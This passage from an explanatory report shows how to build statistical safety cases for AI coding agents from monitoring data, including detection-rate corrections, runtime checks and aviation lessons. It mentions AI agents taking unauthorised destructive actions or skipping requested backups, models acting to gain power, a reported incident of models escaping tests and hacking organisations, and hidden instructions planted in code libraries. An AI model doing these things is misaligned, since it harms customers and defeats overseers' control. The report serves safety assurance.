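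In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, with 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). With 64 crashes, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 25 per cent either way in Waymo's crash rate, which is small compared with the 68 per cent difference.

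The average covers large differences between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports reductions ranging from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, while in Austin the cars did slightly worse than human drivers, though on a small sample. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent). The two analyses count different events and build their human benchmarks differently, so both may be correct. A safety case that cites a reduction for San Francisco therefore has to specify which analysis the figure comes from.

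The study could calculate a rate only for Waymo. It identified 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but had no mileage for either company. Scanlon and colleagues point out that federal rules require crash reports but not mileage.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor with some evidence from design and testing falls between the ignorant observer and one who already believes the claim. Bayesian updating normally requires an assessor to state a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues object that assessors who choose a prior for convenience add assumptions they cannot defend, and those assumptions can decide the result when the data contain few or no failures.

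Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, rather than a complete prior. One such belief might be "I am 90 per cent confident that this system is free of faults". Many complete priors fit that statement, so the method reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them would give after the data arrive.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system is fault-free, meaning that its failure rate is zero, and has no view about what the failure rate would be otherwise. The system then completes k demands without failure. What is the lowest defensible probability that it will complete the next k without failure?

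Suppose first that the doubtful 10 per cent all sits at one failure rate, x. A system with that rate gets through the first period with probability q = (1 − x)ᵏ, and through both periods with probability q². A fault-free system gets through both for certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean second period, given a clean first one, is

(0.9 + 0.1q²) / (0.9 + 0.1q)

The assessor doesn't know x, so the method uses the value that makes this fraction smallest. If x is tiny, q is close to 1 and the fraction is close to 1, because such a system will probably survive the second period too. If x is large, q is close to 0 and the fraction is again close to 1, because such a system would have failed already. The minimum lies between these extremes, and setting the derivative to zero gives q² + 18q − 9 = 0, so q is about 0.487 and the fraction is about 0.974. Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove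 a general result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* which implies that spreading the doubt over several rates cannot make the fraction any smaller.

With k at 300,000, some trial values show the shape:

| Failure rate assumed for the doubtful 10 per cent | Probability of a clean second period |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000,000 | 99.1 per cent |
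| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.0 per cent |
| 1 in 417,000 (the worst case) | 97.4 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 per cent |

So the assessor can claim a probability of at least about 97 per cent, compared with the ignorant observer's 50 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the prior, since someone who is 90 per cent sure that a system never fails already gives any period at least a 90 per cent chance of being clean. For a prior confidence θ, the same algebra gives a minimum of 2√θ/(1 + √θ), which is 83 per cent for an assessor who starts at 50 per cent and 48 per cent for one who starts at 10 per cent.

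### A prior that a language model could deserve

The fault-free prior comes from systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Some of these programs are short, and engineers can check them against a precise specification and look up how often similar programs later proved faulty. No comparable evidence exists for a language model. It normally picks each word at random, weighted by probability, and a dangerous command will usually have some probability, however small. Nobody can write a full specification of what the agent should do. A 90 per cent belief that the coding agent's failure rate is exactly zero would be indefensible, and one confirmed failure would show that the rate is not zero.

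The belief may be defensible for a component that works alongside the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior for self-driving cars could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. The coding agent's equivalent is the program that restricts it to the project folder and the test server. An assessor could be confident that this program has no faults, but that confidence would apply only to preventing actions outside those limits.

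Zhao and colleagues offer a weaker prior for the model. The assessor states some confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering goal, a target stricter than the claim. Suppose the goal is 1 failure in 1,000,000 sessions, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that it is met. After 300,000 clean sessions, the worst-case probability that the next 300,000 will be clean is about 72 per cent, compared with 97 per cent under the stronger prior. Even an agent that exactly met the goal would have only a 74 per cent chance of a clean second period.

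The same prior gives stronger support to the developer's actual claim. The method finds the lowest confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 by putting the assessor's 90 per cent prior confidence exactly at the goal and the remaining 10 per cent just above the limit. After 300,000 clean sessions, confidence in the claim is at least 99 per cent. A more modest prior is also workable for a claim of this size. An assessor who began at 50 per cent would reach 94 per cent. One who began at 10 per cent would reach 62 per cent, and would need about 570,000 clean sessions in total to reach 95 per cent, which would take about another fortnight at 20,000 sessions a day.

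One failure changes the result drastically. The assessor must now also state the lowest failure rate the agent could conceivably have, say 1 in 100 million. If the assessor who began with 50 per cent confidence in the claim sees one failure in 300,000 sessions, the worst-case confidence falls from 94 per cent to about 2 per cent. This happens because the stated beliefs allow the entire 50 per cent assigned to the claim to sit at a rate of 1 in 100 million. A failure within 300,000 sessions would be very unlikely at that rate, so it counts almost entirely against the claim. Few assessors would really believe that an agent that meets its goal must be that reliable. They can avoid the collapse by stating more of what they do believe, for example that the agent is unlikely to be a hundred times better than its goal, provided they do so before the failure happens. Salako and Muhammad stress that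 "conservative" is always relative to the stated beliefs, the model and the question.

### When sessions are not independent

All these figures depend on the 300,000 sessions being independent tests, but real failures often cluster. A customer may give the agent the same unusual task fifty times in a week, or many customers may install a code library containing a hidden instruction on the same afternoon. An agent with a high overall failure rate can therefore run for a long time without failing, until conditions change.

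Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers, the overall failure rate and the probability λ that one failure is immediately followed by another. If sessions are independent, λ equals the failure rate and is practically zero. In their formula for a clean record, raising λ has nearly the same effect as shortening the record, and the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean sessions becomes about 3/(n(1 − λ)). With λ at 0.5, the developer needs 600,000 clean sessions instead of 300,000, and with λ at 0.9 it needs 3 million. At λ = 1, the length of the record makes no difference, because a system whose first session is clean never fails.

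The developer usually doesn't know λ and can't estimate it from a clean record, which has no failures to check for clustering. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor assign a probability to the independence assumption being wrong, and look for the least favourable case. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that an assessor with too little initial confidence can become less confident as clean sessions accumulate. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that the coding agent's failures are independent and occur about once in a million sessions. The other 5 per cent is for the possibility that the agent fails far more often overall, but in long unbroken runs, none of which has begun. After 3 million clean sessions, the assessor's confidence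 that failures are rare and independent has dropped from 95 per cent to about 49. An agent with rare, independent failures should have failed about three times by then, whereas one with clustered failures could easily have a perfect record. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few scattered failures would have been better evidence than none.

If the record is implausibly clean, the developer should check that the monitor is working. The simplest way to allow for clustering is to count in larger units. If the 300,000 sessions came from 3,000 customers, and the agent's failures depended entirely on who was using it, the developer would have only 3,000 independent tests, and the upper limit would be 1 in 1,000. The right limit is probably between that and 1 in 100,000, depending on how much the customers differ, which usage logs can help to establish.

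### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each session failed. Language models offer more information, because a developer can estimate the probability of failure on a prompt by running it many times or reading the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) bases a forecasting method on such estimates. The method estimates, for each prompt in a test set, the probability that the model produces a given bad behaviour, which may be far too small to show up in an ordinary test. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. The highest values in a large sample tend to follow a regular pattern. After a suitable transformation they fall roughly on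 a straight line, and extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports tests of forecasts for behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and acting to gain power. The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many prompts as were used to fit them. For the prompt most likely to produce the behaviour, the forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the measured value in 86 per cent of cases.

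That is impressive for something nobody had yet observed, but a factor of ten is the difference between an agent that satisfies the claim and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts, which is false when attackers search for weaknesses or a new kind of customer arrives. It works only for a behaviour that somebody has defined and can recognise. For an agent that issues dozens of commands in a session, estimating the probability of one destructive sequence may take a very large number of repeated runs.

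The coding agent's developer could still use the method on monitoring data by replaying a sample of real sessions in an isolated copy of the customer's system. If the forecast is that a serious unauthorised action is likely within the next million sessions, the developer has reason to doubt the claim before any customer loses data. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence and shouldn't replace the 300,000 clean sessions.

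### Thirty years of flying

Established safety standards accept "proven in use" arguments, in which a long operating history counts as evidence that a component is safe. The history must meet the conditions above, including comparable use and reliable recording of failures. Without them, a long history can discourage people from looking for hazards.

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the loss, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30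 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the risk of fuel reaching a hot air duct and catching fire, and that the crew would not have died.

The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the Royal Air Force added mid-air refuelling only in 1982, during the Falklands War. Earlier flights contained no evidence about refuelling, and later flights without it contained very little. A fleet might have flown 300,000 hours without a fire, with only 3,000 of those hours on flights with refuelling. The 3/n rule would then support a limit of 1 fire in 100,000 hours for the fleet's past mix of flying, but only 1 in 1,000 hours for flights with refuelling. The coding agent's record has the same weakness. If 600 of its 600,000 clean sessions in a month involved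 a code library with hidden instructions, the limit for such sessions is 1 in 200.

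## Checking that the monitoring sees the failures

Every limit calculated for the coding agent so far assumes that the monitor catches every failure. Suppose the developer plants this month's 200 mock violations and the monitor catches 120. The indicator required at least 190, so the assumption is false, and the developer has to correct its past counts. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a detection rate, which is hard to estimate well.

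### Correcting the bound

A failure enters the record only if it happens and the monitoring catches it. If p is the failure rate and d the detection rate, a session adds a recorded failure with probability p × d, so a clean record limits only that product. An agent that fails once in 100,000 sessions under a perfect monitor leaves the same log, on average, as one that fails once in 10,000 under a monitor that catches a tenth of failures. The zero-failure bound becomes

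p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If monitoring detects 60 per cent of failures, 300,000 sessions with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 60,000 sessions. The developer needs 500,000 such sessions to support a limit of 1 in 100,000.

| Detection rate | Clean sessions needed to support 1 in 100,000 | Days at 20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 300,000 | 15 |
| 95 per cent | 316,000 | 16 |
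| 60 per cent | 500,000 | 25 |
| 30 per cent | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| 10 per cent | 3,000,000 | 150 |

The number of recorded failures needs the same correction. If monitoring catches 60 per cent of failures, three confirmed cases suggest about five in total, and four suggest between six and seven, which exceeds the threshold of 6 in 600,000 sessions.

The detection rate also has to account for every step between an event happening and being counted. If the monitor flags 60 per cent of serious unauthorised actions and the staff who review its flags confirm 80 per cent of the genuine ones, the detection rate is 48 per cent and the developer needs 625,000 clean sessions.

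The method of review can affect a measured failure rate more than the system under review does. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 medical consultations through three AI products that write doctors' notes. AI models flagged possible errors in the notes, and AI reviewers then tried to refute them. Given the same sample of candidate errors, the same reviewing model upheld 9.3 per cent under a strict instruction and 79.0 per cent under a lenient one. A physician checked nine important candidates that the strict review had rejected and found that all nine were genuine failures. Fox and colleagues conclude that any failure rate reflects the method of counting as well as the products. Likewise, a finding of "no failures observed" depends on how the monitoring detects failures as well as on how the agent behaves.

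### Planting known cases

The developer estimated the detection rate in the most direct way, by planting violations and counting how many the monitoring caught. It caught 120 out of 200, which gives an estimate of 60 per cent, with a range of about 53 to 67 per cent due to chance alone. A careful developer would use the lower end, which raises the requirement to about 566,000 clean sessions. With only 20 planted cases and 12 caught, the range would be 39 to 78 per cent, too wide to be of much use.

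More planted cases narrow that range, but they don't help if planted violations are easier to catch than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting a necessary sentence instead of inserting a false one. On the final set, the best tool caught 71 errors and the worst 30. All the tools together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Nobody knows how closely these errors resemble the ones in real papers, so the 71 per cent detection rate applies only to Litvak's errors.

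The coding agent can also fail by omission. If a customer asks for a backup before a database migration and the agent skips it, there is no dangerous command for the monitor to catch. Testing the monitor only on planted violations that involve dangerous commands would not reveal this weakness.

Who writes the planted cases also matters. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), Cao, Deng and Kersting had AI agents write programs for games and other tasks, along with checks to detect when the programs stopped working. They then changed the environment so that some programs failed. In one game, the checks missed 39 per cent of the failures when the researchers wrote the changes, and 59 per cent when the changes came from isolated sessions that could not see the programs. The difference may be partly luck, because a handful of changes caused most of the failures. But a developer whose detection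 rate fell from 61 per cent to 41 per cent would need about 730,000 clean sessions instead of 490,000.

A single detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. An AI checker described in *To Err Is Human* (2025) caught 60 per cent of 90 mistakes inserted into AI papers, with rates ranging from 67 per cent for formulas to 54 per cent for cross-references. Suppose the coding agent's monitor catches 90 per cent of destructive deletions and 30 per cent of misused passwords. It would catch 60 per cent of a set of planted violations split evenly between the two, but if four in five real violations involve passwords, it would catch only 42 per cent of those that occur in deployment.

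The developer should have the planted test cases written by someone who doesn't know the monitor's rules, keep reviewers from knowing which cases are planted, and report the detection rate for each kind of failure. The planted cases should include variations on every real failure found so far, especially those the developer learned about from a customer's complaint rather than from the monitor.

### Comparing two reviews

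The other method uses real failures. Two reviewers search the same sessions separately, and the developer uses the overlap between their findings to estimate the total number of failures, including those both reviewers missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose one review finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second review found 20 of the first review's 40, so it seems to catch about half of all failures. If its 30 are half of the total, the total is about 60:

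40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviews found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different failures out of an estimated 60, so they missed about 10. Their combined detection rate is 83 per cent. Because of chance alone, the true total could be anywhere between about 50 and 70.

Serious unauthorised actions are too rare for this, since an agent that meets the claim would produce at most about six in a month. The developer would have to count a broader class, such as all unauthorised actions, including minor ones, and then argue that the monitoring is at least as good at catching the serious ones.

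The calculation assumes that a failure missed by one review is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's guide to working with AI tools, makes the same assumption in calculating that two tools that each catch 55 per cent of defects will together catch about 80 per cent. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose another 40 failures occurred inside containers that neither review could read. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100 and the combined detection rate 50 per cent.

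Using AI models from different companies as reviewers doesn't stop them from making the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company. They shared far fewer errors with smaller open models, so a weaker model can be more informative as a second reviewer.

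Giving the two reviews different evidence is probably better still. One could be based on the agent's commands and the other on a comparison of the customer's files before and after the session. Cao and colleagues found that, in the game where the programs' own checks missed 59 per cent of failures, a simple rule based only on the programs' results missed 5 per cent.

The estimate can also come out too high. If one review mainly covers deletions and the other mainly covers misused passwords, they might share only 5 findings, and the formula would give 240. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviewers rarely make the same one. If 10 of the first review's 40 findings weren't failures and the second review hadn't listed them, removing them would lower the estimate to 45. Somebody has to confirm each finding before the developer compares the lists.

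A third check is to examine a random sample of what the monitor let through. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in the software that compiles and runs AI models, used a filter to pick out relevant bug reports. Two people then read 600 of the discarded reports and found 4 relevant ones. This implied that the filter had missed about 45 relevant reports in all (range 14 to 111) and kept between 70 and 95 per cent of them. For failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would probably contain none, so the coding agent's developer would do better to sample from the riskiest sessions, such as those in which the agent had access to passwords.

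### Recording the type of failure

A monitor can catch every failure and still leave a record with too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses the example of a safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes, for instance by braking. It can raise a false alarm by intervening without need, or miss a danger by allowing a movement it should have stopped. In the paper's invented log of 50,000 decisions under one set of driving conditions, the monitor raises 2 false alarms and misses 2 dangers.

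The monitor was right on 99.992 per cent of the 50,000 decisions, but its detection rate depends on how many of them called for an intervention. It missed two that did, so it caught 80 per cent of the dangers if there were 10 and 99 per cent if there were 200.

Now suppose the log records only "4 failures", so that all or none of them could be missed dangers. The 95 per cent upper limit on missed dangers would be about 18 in 100,000 decisions if all four failures were missed dangers, and about 6 in 100,000 if none were.

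Salako and Muhammad prove that conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the least favourable conclusion consistent with the assessor's beliefs, can fail to solve this problem. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the monitor meets its target, and believes that it must make some errors but has no view on which type. The monitor then misses one danger. The assessor's beliefs are consistent with assigning the whole 90 per cent to a monitor that raises false alarms but never misses a danger. The miss rules out such a monitor, so worst-case confidence in the target falls to zero, and no number of later correct decisions can restore it.

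If the log had recorded only "1 failure", the assessor would have had to treat it as a failure of unknown type. A good monitor whose only errors are false alarms could have produced that record, so confidence would recover after enough correct decisions. The assessor with less information would end up more confident. This is why Salako and Muhammad warn that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor handles them cautiously.

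As in the earlier example of a single failure, the assessor can avoid this collapse by stating an additional belief beforehand, here a minimum rate for each type of error. In one of the paper's scenarios, regaining the required confidence then takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores the types would require. That scenario has a target failure rate of about 1 in 10 billion, so these numbers don't apply to a coding agent, but ignoring the types would still lead the assessor to underestimate how many correct decisions are needed.

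With a completely clean record, the detailed and coarse analyses give the same answer, so the developer loses nothing by using the coarse one until the first failure. After that, if the failure types weren't recorded, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the result for every possible split of the failures between types (five splits for four failures) and using the lowest. Recording each failure's type when it happens is much easier.

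### Judging an intervention afterwards

When the car's monitor allows a movement, the next few seconds usually show whether that decision was right. An intervention changes what happens next, so if the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or there may have been no danger. Salako and Muhammad point out that what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers would have reacted, has to be reconstructed from data logged beforehand, and that the answer depends on the model used.

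Small differences in distance can separate unnecessary braking from a failure to brake. In the sample log, the monitor brakes when the car is 22.4 metres from an object, and the reconstruction shows that this was unnecessary. At 20.9 metres, with almost the same speeds, the monitor lets the car continue when it should have braked. These cases would be indistinguishable in a log that recorded only "object ahead".

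The coding agent's developer has the same problem whenever its monitor blocks a command. Suppose the monitor blocks 90 commands and 20 serious unauthorised actions get through. If the developer counts every block as a failure prevented, the detection rate is 90 out of 110, or 82 per cent. If only 30 of the blocks were justified, the rate is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent.

To find out which blocks were justified, the developer can save the project files, the customer's instructions and the agent's working state from just before each block, then replay the session in an isolated copy with the block switched off. Each session has to be replayed several times because the agent may act differently on each run. If the agent destroys needed data in 14 of 20 replays, the block was probably right. Replays are less reliable when the agent stops to ask the customer a question, because someone has to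 guess the customer's answer.

### Use that leaves no record

A detection rate applies only where the monitoring runs. Anthropic discovered a large gap in its monitoring in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the automatic checks meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the checks also switched off their logging, so the record of flagged conversations showed no problem.

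Anthropic still had the transcripts and used an AI model to search them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on how many harmful conversations the model failed to flag. Anthropic's February risk assessment had rated the risk as very low without considering these platforms. The company raised that rating to low and said that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

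If the company had deleted the transcripts, it could not have run the search. A developer that keeps logs for 30 days can't investigate a customer's report that a backup disappeared two months ago. But keeping everything for years conflicts with privacy. Rao and colleagues found that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. Even without names, the times and details of an agent's actions can identify a user. The developer can still estimate the detection rate without reading any customer's data by running planted violations from test accounts with the strictest privacy settings.

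Products built by other firms are harder to monitor. When a firm builds the coding agent into its own software, the developer learns how that firm's customers use the agent only if the firm monitors them and shares what it finds. Public incident databases can't supply the missing data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site, and people seldom report safeguards that worked. Users' own reports are also incomplete.

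The gap between actual and detected failures is widest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer receives no logs by default, so it doesn't know how many sessions or failures occur. Users can also remove the monitor or retrain the model. Some users may volunteer their logs, but they are probably more careful than the rest. The detection rate for downloaded copies is effectively zero, so the corrected bound places no limit on failures.

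### Writing the gaps into the safety case

Participants in the CAISI workshops complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. A safety case can deal with part of this by stating how much use the monitoring covered. Suppose the coding agent's developer also sells access to other firms and has released the model's weights. After a month with no recorded failures, its coverage might look like this:

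| Kind of use | Sessions in the month | What the developer has | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own service, logs kept | 450,000 | Commands, alerts and reviews; detection rate of 60 per cent | At most 1 in 90,000 |
| Own service, customer forbids keeping logs | 90,000 | Session counts and unconfirmed alerts | Nothing yet |
| Other firms' products | 60,000 | Session counts | Nothing until the firms share results |
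| Downloaded copies | Unknown | Nothing | Outside the claim |

A developer who ignored the gaps and the detection rate would report 600,000 clean sessions and a limit of 1 in 200,000. The record supports 1 in 90,000, and only for the sessions in the first row. At this pace the developer needs 33 days to support the original claim for those sessions.

Assuming the other rows are similar isn't enough to extend the claim to them. The second and third rows make up a quarter of the 600,000 sessions. Even if the agent never failed in the logged sessions, a failure rate of 4 in 100,000 in the rest would use up the whole allowance. Customers who forbid logging may also have the most sensitive systems, where the same mistake does more damage.

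The narrowed claim should therefore specify the service, the version, the dates, the number of sessions and the assumed detection rate: "In 450,000 logged sessions on our own service in June, fewer than 1 in 90,000 contained a serious unauthorised action, with 95 per cent confidence, if the monitoring catches at least 60 per cent of them." A reviewer can challenge each of these details. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had escaped from tests and hacked three organisations. After the disclosure, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sought such details in a letter asking which period, models and types of test the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

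Narrowing the claim makes it accurate but doesn't protect the customers it leaves out. The developer can require other firms to run the monitor and return monthly counts, including the results of planted violations. It can also run the monitor inside a customer's network and collect only totals. For downloaded copies, it must rely on evidence from before the release, such as tests of the model with its safeguards removed, and it can't withdraw the weights if that evidence is wrong.

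## Using runtime checks as part of the argument

The coding agent's monitor has to judge whether a command would do unauthorised damage, so the developer can only estimate how often it is right. Some runtime checks need no such judgement. For example, a short program that blocks every write outside the project folder only compares two file locations, so engineers may be able to prove that it always works. With such a proof, a safety case can support a stronger claim than it could with the operating record alone.

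### Three things to monitor

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes the core of a safety case as a logical statement:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, S is a description of the system, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means "together prove". If the proof is sound but the system violates the requirement in use, either an assumption was false or the system doesn't match its description.

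Attempting the proof also exposes unwritten assumptions. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, gives the example of two computers that do the same calculation and raise an alarm if their outputs differ. Analysis software kept finding ways for the pair to output a wrong result without raising an alarm, until Rushby added three assumptions. One was that the two computers never receive the same wrong input.

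For the coding agent, R might be that no command changes anything outside the project folder and the test server. S would describe the program that checks permissions, and one assumption would be that every command passes through it. The engineer who discovered that the monitor never read commands inside containers had found that a similar assumption was false.

Rushby proposes monitoring the assumptions, any departures from the behaviour seen in testing, and the safety properties. A false assumption is an early warning, but it may do no harm on a particular occasion, so the right response ranges from logging it to starting a repair. For example, if a customer turns out not to be a programmer, the developer would record that and let the session continue.

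Some assumptions are impossible to check directly. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, swung wildly because its autopilot was responding to practically random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart program assumed at most one would be faulty. To check that assumption, the unit would have had to identify its own faulty components, which is often the hardest part of tolerating faults.

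Comparing the software's behaviour in use with its behaviour in testing can help in such cases. The developer records which sequences of operations occur during tests, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new one appears in use. Some security tools infer normal behaviour from the program's code, but that works badly here because the code already contains the fault. Test records are better because testers would have noticed faulty behaviour and fixed it. An alarm may still mean only that nobody tested the situation. Customers constantly give a coding agent tasks that no tester tried, so its developer would do better to use these alarms to choose sessions for review than to block commands.

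### What a monitor can enforce

A safety property, in the technical sense, requires that something bad never happens, such as "the agent never writes outside the project folder". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually backs up the database".

A monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has only the record of events so far. If the agent is about to write outside the folder, the record plus the next command breaks the rule, so the monitor can refuse the command. But the monitor never has grounds to enforce the rule about the backup, because however long the record is, the agent might still make one.

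Adding a deadline solves this. "The agent backs up the database within ten minutes of opening it" is a safety property, because the bad event is ten minutes passing without a backup. Rushby also adds a deadline in an aircraft example, where a monitor could check that the fuel pumps run at least once an hour.

That example comes from an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Over Europe, two of its engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and whichever seemed healthier was in charge. Both had known faults. The computer in charge gave correct commands, but one of its faults stopped them from reaching the pumps. The backup systems stayed off because the computers had not both reported failure.

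A monitor that checked this computer's commands would have found nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the aircraft also had a separate low-fuel monitor, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. An uneven distribution would have set off an alarm quite early in the flight, with little risk of false alarms. A requirement about fuel distribution belongs in the aircraft's safety case, whereas the software's specification mostly lists tasks to perform.

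A deadline lets a monitor detect inaction, but the monitor can't make the fuel flow. For the coding agent, a rule about order is often better than a deadline. If the check blocks a database migration until a backup has finished, an agent that skips the backup can't do the damage the backup was meant to repair.

### When the response makes matters worse

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls while the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. Its monitoring software classified such a high rate as implausible, treated it as a sign that a data connection had failed, and reset the connection. The reset temporarily blanked the instrument displays the pilots needed for the recovery.

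Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as its designers had specified. The fault was in the specification, because a high roll rate is a poor sign of a broken connection. Proving that the monitor met its specification would not have helped. They therefore separate the question of whether the monitor detects the property it was given from the question of how well that property matches the event that matters. An engineer may be able to prove the first, but the second is a matter of degree, since the match may be good in ordinary flight and bad in a stall.

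The harm a false alarm does matters as much as how often it occurs. A false fuel warning on the A340 would have made the crew run a troubleshooting procedure, but the false alarm on Flight 903 took away the crew's instruments. A coding agent's permission check can do similar harm. Suppose the agent deletes an old database table, and the check then refuses to let it copy the data into a new one. Each decision may follow the rules, but the customer has lost the table. It would be safer to check the whole migration before it begins, or to run it so that a refusal cancels every step.

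The monitor's diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose a response. Rushby notes that a system monitoring a jet engine has only four options: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or use the fire extinguisher. For the coding agent, the monitor's options might be to log the command, refuse it, undo the last step or end the session.

### Moving part of certification to runtime

Certifiers traditionally examine a finished system and try to anticipate every situation it will meet. This is difficult for an adaptive system, such as a flight controller that learns in flight, because nobody can fully specify its behaviour beforehand. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) proposes doing some of the checking while the system is running.

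Rushby argues that a runtime check has less to cover than a check made before release. The settings for an aircraft's shared computers can fill 50,000 lines, and a manufacturer may sell many configurations, but each aircraft needs only its own to be right, and a program could check that one when it loads. Similarly, a check during operation has to cover only the states the system can reach from its present state, rather than every state it might reach, as an analysis before release must. Rushby concludes that runtime methods could be more credible than the same methods at the design stage.

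The coding agent's developer could use runtime checks because every customer has a different arrangement of folders, servers and passwords, and testers have seen few of them. Before each session, a program could confirm that the agent's account has no access to a production database and that the agent can reach only the test server. These checks would provide evidence from every session for the second assumption in the safety case.

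There is also a practical case for the change. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that assurance methods lag two to four steps behind deployment. A certificate that takes a year to obtain is of little use when the developer updates the product every week.

However, only automated calculations can move to runtime. People still have to decide whether a requirement is the right one and whether 1 failure in 100,000 sessions is acceptable. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby rejects the idea that runtime methods should replace assurance before release. He argues that traditional methods already work so well that accidents seldom occur in the conditions engineers anticipated, so runtime checks are most useful outside those conditions.

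This reason doesn't apply to a language model, because its developer can't offer assurance of that quality even for ordinary use. A safety case for a coding agent therefore has to rely more on runtime checks than one for an aircraft does. But this makes it more important to assure the checks beforehand, because nothing else in the argument is as strong.

Conditional safety certificates, which Schneider introduced for systems that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, are a compromise between the two positions. The manufacturer does the safety engineering before release and certifies a set of promises, each with conditions. At runtime, the system only checks which conditions hold. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply this to two trucks that drive close together to save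 fuel. The rear truck can promise safety at the shortest distance if three conditions hold:

- The radio delay is below 300 milliseconds.
- The truck can measure its own speed reliably.
- The speed that the front truck reports is at most 2 km/h too high.

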